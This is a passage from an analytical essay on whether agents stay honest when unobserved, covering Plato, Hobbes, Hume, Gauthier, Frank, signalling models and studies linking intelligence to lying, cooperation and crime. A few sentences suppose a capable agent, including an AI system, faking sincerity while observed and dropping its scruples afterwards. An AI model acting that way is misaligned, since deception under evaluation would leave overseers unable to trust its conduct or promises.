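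The ring reduces the chance of detection, q, to zero. Glaucon then makes the test harder. A man known to be just receives honours and rewards, so observers can't tell whether he cares about justice or about the rewards. Glaucon therefore compares an unjust man with a perfect reputation to a just man whom everyone thinks wicked until he dies, and asks which is happier. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue arguing that the just man is. Glaucon offers no evidence for his guess about the rings, though psychologists have since tested milder versions of it.

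Thomas Hobbes considered a challenge that needs no magic in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). A character he calls the Foole claims that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever one benefits from doing so. The Foole's best case is a breach that wins a kingdom, because a king no longer has to fear what other people think of him or could do to him. He has nothing to lose even if everyone knows what he did (q = 1).

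Hobbes replies that nobody can survive for long without allies. A man who breaks agreements, and so declares that he thinks this reasonable, can stay in a society only if the others fail to see the danger, and he can't reasonably count on their mistakes. This is a good reply to someone who betrays people openly, but someone who cheats in secret declares nothing. Other people's mistakes are also sometimes predictable. A trader who knows that only one customer in ten checks invoices can count fairly safely on the other nine not to notice if he overcharges them.

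Hobbes also distinguishes just people from just acts. An unjust man remains unjust even when fear makes him behave well. A just man scorns to owe his comfort to fraud, and Hobbes thinks this scorn is rare.

David Hume's "sensible knave" is harder to answer than Hobbes's Foole. In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a man who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but breaks the rule when doing so would enrich him without doing society much damage. The knave can accept everything Hobbes says about the value of allies and still apply the honesty condition case by case, judging each case correctly.

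Hume admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. He appeals mainly to peace of mind and the pleasure of looking back on one's good conduct, which he thinks honest people would not exchange for money. This appeal works only on people who already dislike being dishonest. He adds that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to one temptation too many and ruin themselves. That warning is fair, but it applies less to knaves with better judgement and self-control. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) concludes that Hume knew his argument failed but offered it because it is generally true and good for society.

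### Gauthier on becoming trustworthy

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a self-interested person has good reason to become honest. His argument, which MacIntosh outlines in *Two Gauthiers?*, runs roughly like this:

1. People want to make agreements with partners who will keep them.
2. People can partly read one another's dispositions.
3. Someone disposed to keep agreements with similar people will therefore get opportunities that a cheat does not, and will do better overall.
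4. So it is rational to acquire that disposition.
5. Once someone has it, it is rational to act on it, even when cheating would pay more.

Gauthier calls people with this disposition constrained maximisers, in contrast to straightforward maximisers, who always choose whichever act benefits them most. Constrained maximisers cooperate only with people they take to be like themselves.

How well do people have to read each other for this to work? Suppose strangers play the prisoner's dilemma from the Warwick experiment once (48 each for joint cooperation, 25 each for joint defection, and 50 and 12 if only one defects). Half of the players are constrained. When two constrained people meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained person meets a straightforward one, the straightforward one passes as honest 30% of the time and exploits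 the other, and otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are:

- constrained: ½ × (0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 25) + ½ × (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 25) = 32.25
- straightforward: ½ × (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 25) + ½ × 25 = 28.75

Constrained people do better in this case. But if cheats could pass as honest 60% of the time, constrained people would average 30.3 and straightforward people 32.5.

More generally, let r be the share of constrained people, p the chance that two of them recognise each other, and f the chance that a cheat fools one of them. Joint cooperation gives each player 23 more than joint defection, a successful cheat gains 25, and the victim loses 13. Being constrained therefore pays when

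23rp > 25rf + 13(1 − r)f.

| Share of constrained people (r) | Lowest ratio of p to f at which constraint pays | Highest f if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.17 | 13% |
| 50% | 1.65 | 48% |
| 90% | 1.15 | 70% |

Honest people need to be only slightly better than chance at telling each other from cheats where honest people are common, but very good at it where they are rare. This makes it hard to see how honesty could start in a population of cheats. Bigger temptations also raise the requirement. If a successful cheat got 100 instead of 50, the ratio in the middle row would be 3.83. And if cheats pass as honest just as often as honest people do, constraint never leaves an agent better off, however common honest people are.

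The argument also requires each person to know that the other can read dispositions, and that the other knows the same about them. Otherwise an honest person might refuse to cooperate for fear that the other will mistake them for a cheat.

If the argument works, it solves the last-period problem, because a constrained maximiser will cooperate with another constrained maximiser even in the final round of a game of known length.

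### Frank on emotions that are hard to fake

Gauthier did not explain what would hold people to their disposition when the time came to act on it. In 1988 the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions would do this. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's book, that guilt restrains people when a cool calculation would favour cheating, and that anger makes them punish a cheat when such a calculation would favour letting the matter go.

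A simple game illustrates why guilt could be profitable. Anna has 3 euros and can pass them to Ben. If she does, the experimenter doubles the money to 6, and Ben decides how much to return. If Ben cares only about money, he will keep all 6. Anna foresees this and passes nothing, so Ben gets nothing. But if she can see that guilt would make him return 4, she will pass the money and end up with 4 euros, and Ben will have 2 instead of nothing.

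A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books notes the apparent paradox that emotional people do better for themselves than selfish, calculating ones. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* resolves it by distinguishing a person's immediate self-interest from the eventual reward. Ben returns the money because he would feel bad otherwise, and he benefits because people like Anna trust him. The same theory covers less attractive behaviour, because the emotions that make people keep their promises can also make them seek revenge. Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, a feud that no coolly rational person would have pursued.

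*Cooperating to show that you care* distinguishes signals of ability, such as philanthropy that displays wealth, from signals of intent, which show that someone will carry out a promise or threat. Visible guilt is a signal of intent, whereas returning an overpayment that only a rich trader could afford to give up is a signal of ability. Intentions seem easier to fake than wealth. Frank's answer, according to *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), is that the emotions that make people generous also produce outward signs that are hard to fake.

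But the study itself found that strangers who had only made small talk could not pick out the defectors. A short chat gives people little information, and old friends can presumably read each other better. But old friends also know how each other has behaved, so reputation could explain their trust. Frank's theory would add most where people have no such record, as with the strangers in this study, who could not tell who would defect.

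Guilt can be added to the honesty condition. If keeping the money would make the trader feel bad to an extent worth G, honesty pays when

g ≤ G + q × δv/(1 − δ).

When q is zero, the trader will still return any sum up to G. So a trader with a guilt of 500 would return 100 in secret but keep 1,000, and might well do what Gyges did to gain a kingdom. Guilt of this sort makes honesty in secret possible, but only when the gain from cheating is small enough. A settled conscience would have to keep the trader from comparing the guilt with the gain at all.

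### Cooperating without looking

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, offer a model of why people might do this. They start from the observation that people are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and suspicious of one who asks how long it is. Their model is a repeated game, and each round has four steps:

1. An envelope arrives containing the amount that player 1 could gain by defecting in this round, which is usually small but occasionally large.
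2. Player 1 decides whether to look inside.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both choices, continues the relationship or ends it.

Suppose a supplier earns 1 from each honest deal with a buyer. As long as the buyer stays, there is a 90% chance of another deal, so an honest relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the supplier. In nine deals out of ten the supplier could gain 2 by cheating, and in the tenth it could gain 30. The buyer gains 1 from an honest deal and loses 20 from a dishonest one.

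If the buyer objects only to cheating, a supplier who looks will be honest about the small sums and cheat when 30 is available, because 30 is more than 10. The buyer would lose an average of 1.1 per deal with such a supplier (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1), so the buyer does better to leave any supplier who looks, even one who has been honest so far. Looking then ends the relationship, so a supplier who looks might as well cheat, for an average gain of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8. That is less than 10, so the supplier does best by staying honest and never looking.

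In general, let a be what player 1 earns from a cooperative round, w the chance of another round, and p the chance that the temptation is the small one, c<sub>l</sub>, and not the large one, c<sub>h</sub>. Cooperating without looking is stable when

a/(1 − w) ≥ pc<sub>l</sub> + (1 − p)c<sub>h</sub>,

whereas cooperating after looking is stable only when a/(1 − w) ≥ c<sub>h</sub>. For someone who doesn't look, only the average temptation matters. For someone who looks, the biggest one does.

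Agents don't have to reason their way to cooperating without looking. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that began with random mixtures of strategies, and let the more successful strategies spread. Some populations ended up cooperating without looking, but others ended in universal defection, which is also always stable.

In a variant of the game, the chance of another round varies, and player 1 learns it by looking. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them when nobody is. This comes close to describing a settled conscience. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) reaches a similar result for a game played only once. People who don't look make more attractive partners because large temptations will not sway them.

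Such a conscience still depends on circumstances. If the supplier's large temptation were 100 instead of 30, the average temptation would be 11.8, and not looking would no longer be worthwhile. Hoffman and colleagues apply the same idea to love, which they expect to survive a single temptation but not a lasting improvement in someone's alternatives. A trader with such a conscience might return every overpayment for years, then stop after acquiring a ring that worked for life.

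### Experiments on uncalculating cooperation

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory with two experiments using economic games. In the first, participants could find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they reached their decision. Other participants trusted the uncalculating cooperators more than the calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

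These results offer mixed support for the conscience view. How people decide seems to reveal something real about them. But a person with a settled conscience would not calculate more in private, so at least some participants were calculating less when observed in order to look good.

The results may also be unreliable. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempt as one of 26 repeated online experiments, of which 14 succeeded, with samples averaging 3.5 times as large as the originals. Only one finding from each paper was retested, so the failure doesn't necessarily extend to everything Jordan and colleagues reported.

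Some of the background evidence has weakened too. Hoffman and colleagues offered their model partly to explain why people cooperate more when they decide quickly. A *Registered Replication Report* (2017), in which many laboratories repeated one of the main experiments on this effect, found no sign that time pressure causes cooperation. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more, but this probably reflects differences in who obeyed them. Studies of people's opinions give the theory some further support. In one experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite, readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of people who hesitated first.

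### Mimics, motives and intelligence

All these arguments are vulnerable to a perfect mimic, who gains the same trust as an honest person and also keeps the proceeds of cheating. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can deliberate while appearing not to. They note in defence that people who deliberate take longer, ask questions, and show it in their pupils and heart rate. This defence is reasonable for a colleague weighing up a favour, but less so for a trader who can study the accounts alone all evening.

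Philosophers have also attacked the fifth step of Gauthier's argument, which moves from having a rational disposition to acting rationally. Suppose customers will deal only with traders who have taken a pill that makes them return every overpayment. A selfish trader would have good reason to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that returning the money is rational each time. By then the trader already has the customer's business, and the pill may be making the trader act against their own interests. By 2013, Gauthier had stopped describing rational cooperation as constrained maximisation. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory relies on a version of the same idea and has the same problems.

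Frank can partly defend his view, because it requires only that guilt makes people return the money, whether or not returning it is rational. But a theory about the feelings people happen to have can't persuade a knave who lacks them. It also gives a selfish agent that could edit its own feelings a reason to keep guilt while others are deciding whether to trust it, and to delete the guilt afterwards.

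People can also rely on a disposition that isn't morally good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model in which people make costly contributions to earn observers' trust. Whether the contributions benefit anyone else doesn't affect whether people make them, so the model applies equally well to displays of loyalty that help nobody. A gang can value a member who would never betray it for the same reasons that a customer values an honest trader.

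Greater intelligence could help cheats imitate sincerity and help observers see through them. In Gauthier's model, what matters is the ratio of p to f, so these effects might cancel out if everyone became cleverer together. But an agent much cleverer than the people around it could pass as honest almost whenever it liked. It might also look at a temptation without anyone noticing, because it could size it up instantly, without hesitating or asking questions. Observers should therefore give less weight to apparent sincerity the more capable an agent is relative to them. The same problem affects how far anyone can rely on an AI system's promises.

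### Conduct when q is zero

The reputation view predicts that an agent will behave worse as the chance of detection, q, falls, and will take any gain, however small, when q is zero. The conscience view predicts that an agent with a settled conscience will behave well even then.

An agent responds to the chance of detection it believes in, which an experimenter can't fully control. *Why humans might help strangers* discusses the possibility that people evolved to behave as though someone might always be watching. This is a sensible way to err if being caught acting selfishly is worse for a person than helping when nobody sees. A trader with this habit would return money in secret only out of an ingrained concern for reputation. One way to tell the habit from a conscience would be to let the trader learn from experience that nobody ever finds out, which should weaken only the habit. Increasing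 the sum would help to identify a trader who is honest in secret only because of guilt, since at some point the gain from keeping the money would exceed G.

The two views also make different predictions about intelligent agents. A more intelligent agent is better at noticing when it is safe to cheat, so if reputation keeps agents honest, the gap between their public and secret conduct should grow with their intelligence. If they have a settled conscience, there should be no gap, however intelligent they are.

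## Do more intelligent people behave better?

If only concern for reputation kept people honest, cleverer people should lie more than others when nobody can catch them. The die-roll task comes close to testing this, because a participant who thinks for a moment will realise that nobody could prove a report false.

### Honesty about private dice

Ruffle and Tobol found the opposite of what the prediction implies. Among 427 Israeli soldiers rolling a die for early leave, each extra point on the army's entrance assessment was associated with a reported roll 0.13 points lower. Assessment scores ranged from 45 to 56, so the highest scorers' fitted reports were about 1.4 points lower than the lowest scorers'.

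A soldier needs a score of 52 to qualify for officer training. The 221 soldiers below that threshold reported an average die roll of 4.21. The 206 at or above it reported an average of 3.5, the average expected from honest reports. The high scorers reported sixes 12% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance, so a few of them may have rolled a six but reported a lower number to avoid looking greedy.

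The entrance score explains only about 4% of the variation in soldiers' reports. Some of the remaining variation comes from the luck of the die, which makes the link look weaker than it is.

The 156 civilians earned 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each point they reported. They had taken the army's assessment years before, and each additional point on it was associated with a report about 0.2 points lower. They also solved 12 puzzles from the Raven test.

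| Raven puzzles solved | People | Average report | Share claiming a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 40 | 4.98 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 28 | 4.50 | 21% |
| 11 | 43 | 3.65 | 12% |
| 12 | 45 | 3.78 | 11% |
| Expected from honest reports | | 3.50 | 17% |

In the lowest group, 19 of 40 people claimed a six, when chance would give about seven. The 88 people who solved 11 or 12 puzzles averaged 3.7, close enough to the 3.5 expected by chance that the difference could be luck. So almost all the detectable lying came from the other 68, which is a small sample for a general claim. The civilians also took the cognitive reflection test, which has three questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. Of those who got none right, 41.5% claimed a six, compared with 7.7% of those who got all three right.

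Civilians' entrance scores correlated at 0.80 with their Raven scores, and hardly at all with how honest they said they were. The army's assessment therefore seems to predict honesty mainly because it measures intelligence, even though its interviewers try to spot liars. Income, employment and university degrees did not predict what civilians reported, and when Ruffle and Tobol controlled for them, the link between Raven scores and reports barely changed. This counts against the idea that cleverer people were honest because they needed the money less.

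Ruffle and Tobol suggest that clever people may be honest about a die roll that nobody else can see because everyone notices what they could gain by lying, but it takes more thought to notice the drawbacks. A clever participant may wonder about a hidden camera, or foresee that claiming a false six would make them think of themselves as a cheat. Cleverer people may also be quicker to recognise the task as a test of honesty, and so to apply the rule that people should tell the truth.

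How far the result generalises depends on which explanation is right. Someone who tells the truth because they are worried about a camera would lie if they were sure there was none. Someone protecting their self-image has a motive like guilt, which a large enough sum might overcome, and Ruffle and Tobol wonder whether the link would hold at higher stakes. Someone who tells the truth because they recognise a test might behave differently when they don't think they're being tested.

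Self-control may matter too. In a companion study of the same soldiers, Ruffle and Tobol found that those who took part early in the week, when Thursday's early leave was still days away, reported lower numbers than those who took part later. This roughly fits Socrates's account of near and distant pleasures.

Ruffle and Tobol also give two reasons why the result might not hold elsewhere. First, anyone can see how to cheat in the die-roll task and what they would gain. Where the gains are hidden and the downsides are obvious, more intelligent people may be more likely to find the opportunity and take it. For example, an accounts clerk who can't understand the company's books can't falsify them. Second, more intelligent people tend to reach positions with more power and money, which bring larger and more frequent temptations.

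### Weaker and contrary results

The idea that clever people are more honest is old in psychology. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested more than 10,000 children for cheating, lying and stealing. Their best estimate, which Ruffle and Tobol quote, was a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6 between intelligence and a theoretical combination of all their tests of deception. Later studies found that students with low grades cheat most in exams. But a student who already knows the answers has no reason to copy them, so evidence from schoolwork probably makes intelligence look more important for honesty than it is.

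Ruffle and Tobol also cite an experiment by Toke Fosgaard and colleagues (2013) in which people who did better on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to cheat. Fosgaard's team designed the experiment to separate the effect of realising that cheating is possible from the effect of believing that other people cheat. If some participants had to work out for themselves that they could cheat, Ruffle and Tobol's caveat about hidden gains would predict this result.

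A third paper they cite, by Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely (2012), found no significant link between intelligence and dishonesty. Relying on it would be unwise, because a journal later retracted a different 2012 paper on honesty, which Gino and Ariely co-wrote with others, over evidence of fabricated data. Both deny fabricating data.

The most direct follow-up to Ruffle and Tobol's work was less conclusive in its final version than in its first. In the working paper, *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021), Michalis Drouvelis and Graeme Pearce compared people with high and low Raven scores in a die-roll task. Some participants could earn money for themselves by lying, and others could earn it for a charity. Low scorers lied in both cases, while high scorers lied only when the money went to the charity.

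For the published version of *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?*, Drouvelis and Pearce (2023) added a second task called a mind game. In games of this kind, people typically pick a number in their heads, watch a die roll and then say whether it matched, so even a hidden camera could not expose a lie. In their summary of this version, Drouvelis and Pearce no longer claim that high scorers are honest when lying would benefit themselves. They report only "limited evidence" that more intelligent people lie more when a charity benefits.

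Both versions suggest that clever people don't have a general aversion to lying. Drouvelis and Pearce think their results fit theories of self-image, since a person who lies for a charity can still feel generous. This explanation would also fit one of Ruffle and Tobol's. But if the honesty of high scorers is hard to find in a second set of experiments, the large differences among the 156 civilians may partly be due to chance.

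*More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* (Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which the researchers could identify individual lies. In the first of three experiments, 76 Polish volunteers answered an online questionnaire about their views. The next day, in a brain scanner, they answered the same questions from eight imaginary speed-dates. One date might be a devout Catholic and another a firm atheist. Each date reacted to every answer with a smiling or frowning face, and the volunteers could double their pay if all eight wanted to see them again. The researchers counted how often each volunteer lied when the truth would have displeased the date.

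Sarzyńska and colleagues had expected more intelligent people to lie more, because lying well takes mental effort that they can manage more easily. Across the experiments, disagreeable people and intelligent extraverts were the most likely to lie. But the samples were small, and the researchers had told the speed-daters that they could succeed either by being honest or by adapting their answers. The lies were also mild, such as telling an imaginary Catholic what she would like to hear, which is more like tact than theft.

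It is also unclear whether intelligent people lie more convincingly. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars* reports a study in which 55 people each told two true stories and one false story about their lives. The storytellers' intelligence was unrelated to how many listeners failed to pick out the false story. The study was small and tested only one kind of lie, but it is a reason not to assume that intelligent people are much harder to catch lying in conversation. It is weaker evidence about lies that depend on planning, such as false accounts.

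There is little sign that higher intelligence makes people less callous. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combines 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold, strategic willingness to use other people), and finds no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of the three. However, people who scored higher on one component of psychopathy, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour, tended to be slightly less intelligent.

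### Cooperation when partners can respond

The Warwick experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma show more clearly how intelligence affects conduct, because they followed the same people over many rounds. People with high intelligence scores ended up cooperating about twice as often as those with low scores, and Proto and colleagues used other games to find out why.

One was the stag hunt, in which two players get 48 points each if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Anyone who abandons a successful stag hunt immediately scores less, so neither player is tempted to defect. Both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so.

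In another game, the players got 48 points each if both held back. If only one pushed for more, that player got 52 and the other got 12. If both pushed, they got 10 each. Pushing could therefore gain a player 4 points immediately, but it risked losing far more in later rounds. Over time, high scorers more often ended up both holding back, while low scorers did so less often.

The lasting gap between the groups therefore appeared where a small immediate gain conflicted with a larger later loss. Proto and colleagues compare the low scorers' lapses to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. In one test of goal neglect, people see pairs of letters and numbers and read out any letter on the right, until a minus sign appears, which means they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores more often ignore the sign, though they can state the rule correctly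 when asked. In the same way, a player might know that cooperating earns more in the long run, and intend to cooperate as much as anyone else does, yet still take the extra 2 points. Poor foresight could also cause the gap, if low scorers didn't realise that defecting would lose them more later.

Who people played with also mattered. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose in both groups, and the low scorers' earnings gradually caught up. Proto and colleagues estimate that playing in a low-scoring session instead of a mixed one reduced a player's earnings by about 3 points a round, whatever the player's own score. High scorers punished defection at least as consistently as low scorers did, so they may have taught their partners that defecting would earn them less. Intelligent people may therefore behave well partly because they deal with other intelligent people.

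Foresight can't explain everything that clever people do in these games. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier study by Burks and colleagues (2009), who used a trust game like the one between Anna and Ben. People with higher intelligence scores passed more money to their partners. In Ben's position, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. The game had no later rounds, so a purely selfish player would have returned nothing. This looks more like a conditional sense of fairness than a calculation.

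Lambrecht and colleagues tested how knowing a partner's intelligence affects cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. All 100 participants took a Raven test. In half of the conditions, they then saw a line on the screen marking their own score and their partner's approximate score. This information cut the odds that a player would open with cooperation by about 74%. Most players still cooperated, so the cooperation rate fell by only around 12 percentage points. The fall was larger when the partners' scores were further apart.

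Most of the change came from the more able player in each pair, who was less willing to start by cooperating when they could see that their partner had a lower score. As a result, the less able partners earned about 2.3 points less in first rounds. The evidence that less able players also became less cooperative was weak, and by some measures they became more cooperative.

Lambrecht and colleagues also used a second game, the battle of the sexes, in which two players must agree on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives the first player 48 and the second 25, the other reverses these payoffs, and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. Taking turns is the fair solution. When players could see that they were more able than their partners, their odds of pressing for their own preferred outcome rose by about 32%. They did not get that outcome any more often, but their partners got theirs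 less often. When the researchers cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12, the more able players tended to give way instead, perhaps because they expected more resistance.

These results suggest that some of the cooperation among clever people depends on their thinking well of each other's abilities. An agent that calculates what its partner is likely to do has a reason to treat a less able partner worse, because that partner may break off cooperation by mistake or give in when pushed. Having better values would give an agent no obvious reason to do so.

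### Convictions for violence

Laboratory games have small stakes, whereas criminal records include conduct that does serious harm. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Nearly all Swedish men took an intelligence test at about 18, when the army called them up, and national registers record every conviction. Test scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 2.

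The lower men scored, the more likely they were to have a violent conviction, and this held at every level of the scale. In the researchers' sample of brothers, men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and those with one averaged 3.8, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Men convicted of threats or robbery had the lowest averages.

Poverty or a chaotic home might cause both low scores and violence. Controlling for family income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the result, but these are crude measures of a childhood. So Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing, including parts that researchers can't measure. They used a probit model, which converts a score into a probability using a bell-shaped curve. A more negative coefficient means the risk of conviction falls more steeply as intelligence rises.

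| Comparison | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Men in general (full-brother sample) | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers raised together | −0.10 |

Suppose a man of average intelligence has a 6% chance of being convicted of a violent crime. With a coefficient of −0.19, the chance is about 12% for a man one standard deviation below average and about 2.7% for a man one standard deviation above. With a coefficient of −0.10, the figures are about 9% and 4%.

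The link is weaker between brothers, but some of the weakening comes from errors in measuring intelligence. Brothers tend to have similar abilities, so error makes up a larger part of the difference between their scores than between unrelated people's. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, for a test of normal reliability, this alone would move the coefficient for full brothers from −0.19 to between −0.17 and −0.14. The actual figure was −0.10, so something else that brothers share, perhaps the way their parents raised them, must explain part of the link. Frisell and colleagues conclude that childhood environment does not explain most of it.

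That still doesn't prove that low intelligence causes violence. Impulsiveness runs in families about as strongly as intelligence does, so brothers differ in it about as much, and comparing them can't remove its influence. A boy who acts without thinking may do badly on tests and get into fights for the same reason.

The other difficulty is that the registers record convictions, not crimes. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify, more truthful under questioning and less successful in court. But differences in who gets caught would have to be very large to explain the whole pattern. In the example above, men one standard deviation below average are about 4.5 times as likely to have a conviction as men one standard deviation above. If both groups were equally violent, the less intelligent men would have to be about 4.5 times as likely to be convicted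 for their violence. Even on the figures for full brothers, they would have to be more than twice as likely.

A difference of that size seems unlikely for assault, since the victim can often identify the attacker. Earlier research found a similar link between intelligence and the offences people admit to in surveys, though clever people may be more careful about what they admit. For fraud or bribery, where the victim may never learn of the crime, the same difference would be easy to believe. Violence also tends to be impulsive and bring little reward, so a study of violent crime is likely to find the protective effect of intelligence at its strongest.

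### What intelligent people say they value

If intelligence improved people's values, it should show when researchers ask about them. Two large pieces of research point in opposite directions.

Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes two British studies by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates. Participants answered a questionnaire about six "moral foundations", concerns that some psychologists think underlie moral judgement: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. People who scored higher on verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning attached less importance to all six. The associations were modest, and the pattern was almost the same in both studies, which had 463 and 857 participants.

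Higher intelligence went with weaker attachment to authority and purity, as many people would have predicted, but also with less concern about care and equality, which is more surprising. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical people rely less on quick emotional reactions and are more inclined to question moral claims. If so, intelligent people may give cautious survey answers without treating anyone worse.

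*Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024) studied 15,552 Australian adults. Those with higher general intelligence placed more value on benevolence (the welfare of people close to them) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature). They also cared more about thinking for themselves, and less about security, tradition and conformity. This seems to support Singer's idea that reasoning widens the circle of concern.

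But these people answered the questions as part of a job application. Employers would rather hire someone helpful than someone indifferent to others, and clever applicants may see this more readily. Sarzyńska and colleagues cite research showing that highly intelligent people are better at faking personality questionnaires to suit an employer. Faking is probably not the whole explanation, though, because clever applicants also gave less weight to conformity, which many employers like.

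The two findings may also conflict less than they seem. Researchers often score values questionnaires like the one Anglim and Marty used by comparing each answer with the same person's average. Suppose one person rates benevolence 5 and tradition 5, and another rates them 4 and 1. The second person gives both values lower ratings, but rates benevolence 1.5 points above their own average, while the first person rates it exactly at theirs. More intelligent people could therefore endorse every moral concern less strongly and still give benevolence a higher priority relative to their other values.

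According to PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self directedness and benevolence study finds*, the links between intelligence and the values of benevolence and universalism in Anglim and Marty's data came entirely from crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was linked only to caring less about security and tradition. If reasoning by itself made people more benevolent, fluid intelligence should have predicted benevolence too. The pattern fits better with people picking up these values along with knowledge, from schools, books or the people around them.

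Research on political attitudes also suggests that education plays a part. In *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, Petrova (2026) describes a study that followed people from childhood. Those with higher childhood intelligence tended to have more socially progressive attitudes as adults, but this depended heavily on whether they had gone to college. The study doesn't establish whether progressive attitudes are better, but it suggests that the same ability can lead to different values in different surroundings.

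Trust shows a similar pattern. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* describes Dawson's study, in which people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to say that others can be trusted. The link was about half as strong for people who had a disadvantaged childhood. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* explains that people who grow up amid crime and unreliable institutions have fewer chances to learn that trust is rewarded. An able child in such a place may rightly learn to be careful. Trusting others is different from being trustworthy, but the two are likely to go together when cooperation depends on what people expect of each other.

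More intelligent people do not seem to favour a particular moral theory either. In *Bright mind, moral mind* (2019), Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues asked 675 people about dilemmas in which they could save several lives by sacrificing one. The correlation between intelligence and choosing the sacrifice was −0.02, and intelligence was also unrelated to preferring the opposite answer, that one must not actively harm the victim. Singer's account might suggest that better reasoners would choose the sacrifice more often, since giving equal weight to everyone's interests would generally favour it. However, these dilemmas are a poor measure of concern for strangers, because a callous person may also be willing to kill one to save five. Bostyn and colleagues note that intelligence might still be related to other kinds of impartial reasoning, such as willingness to help people far away.

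### Which explanations fit best

Self-control explains more of these results than any other single factor. It would explain why low scorers in the repeated games broke off cooperation that was benefiting them, why intelligence is related to the impulsive side of psychopathy and not to callousness, and why the link with violent crime is so consistent. It could also explain the die-roll results, since the cognitive reflection test measures whether people can resist the first answer that occurs to them. None of these studies settles whether self-control is part of intelligence or a separate trait that tends to accompany it.

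Foresight best explains how high scorers adjusted to circumstances. They cooperated when the game was likely to continue, mostly stopped when it was not, and became warier when they learned that a partner was less able. Foresight explains less well why some participants reported private dice rolls honestly, since they gained nothing from it that an experimenter could see. Either they overestimated the chance of detection, or they cared about being honest, at least when only a few dollars were at stake.

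The evidence that intelligence gives people better goals is weaker. Burks and colleagues' trust game and the values of the Australian job applicants support this idea, but the British respondents with higher scores cared less about every moral foundation, and the high scorers at Warwick were no more likely than the low scorers to say they had cooperated because it was right. When values do vary with intelligence, the direction seems to depend heavily on schooling and upbringing.

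If self-control and foresight explain most of the link between intelligence and good behaviour, intelligence should protect best against wrongs that are impulsive, easily detected or self-defeating, and least against wrongs that need patience and planning. Most of the research has studied the first kind. It gives the grain trader's customers some reason to think that a clever trader is less likely to grab cash from an open till, but very little reason to think the same about falsifying the accounts.

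## Do richer people behave more honestly?

Signalling theorists expect rich people to be more honest than poor people, at least in public, because a given sacrifice is easier for them to bear. The reputation account predicts the same wherever a rich person's reputation is worth more relative to what they could gain by cheating. Rich people may well have more to lose. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* reports a survey in which 2,110 Americans each read about an unethical act by someone of high or low status. Participants judged the same acts less acceptable and more harmful to society when the person had high status.

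The opposing view is that money shields people from the consequences of their actions. Rich people can pay to fix the problems they cause and depend less on other people's goodwill, so they may care less about others.

Both predictions can be true, because losing a given sum matters less to a rich person, whether they give it up to be honest or pay it as a fine. In the logarithmic model used earlier, a fine of 200 lowers utility by about 0.002 for someone with 100,000 and by about 0.11 for someone with 2,000. So even if rich and poor people had identical values, the rich might behave better when honesty costs money and worse when the punishment is a fixed fine.

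### Piff's seven studies

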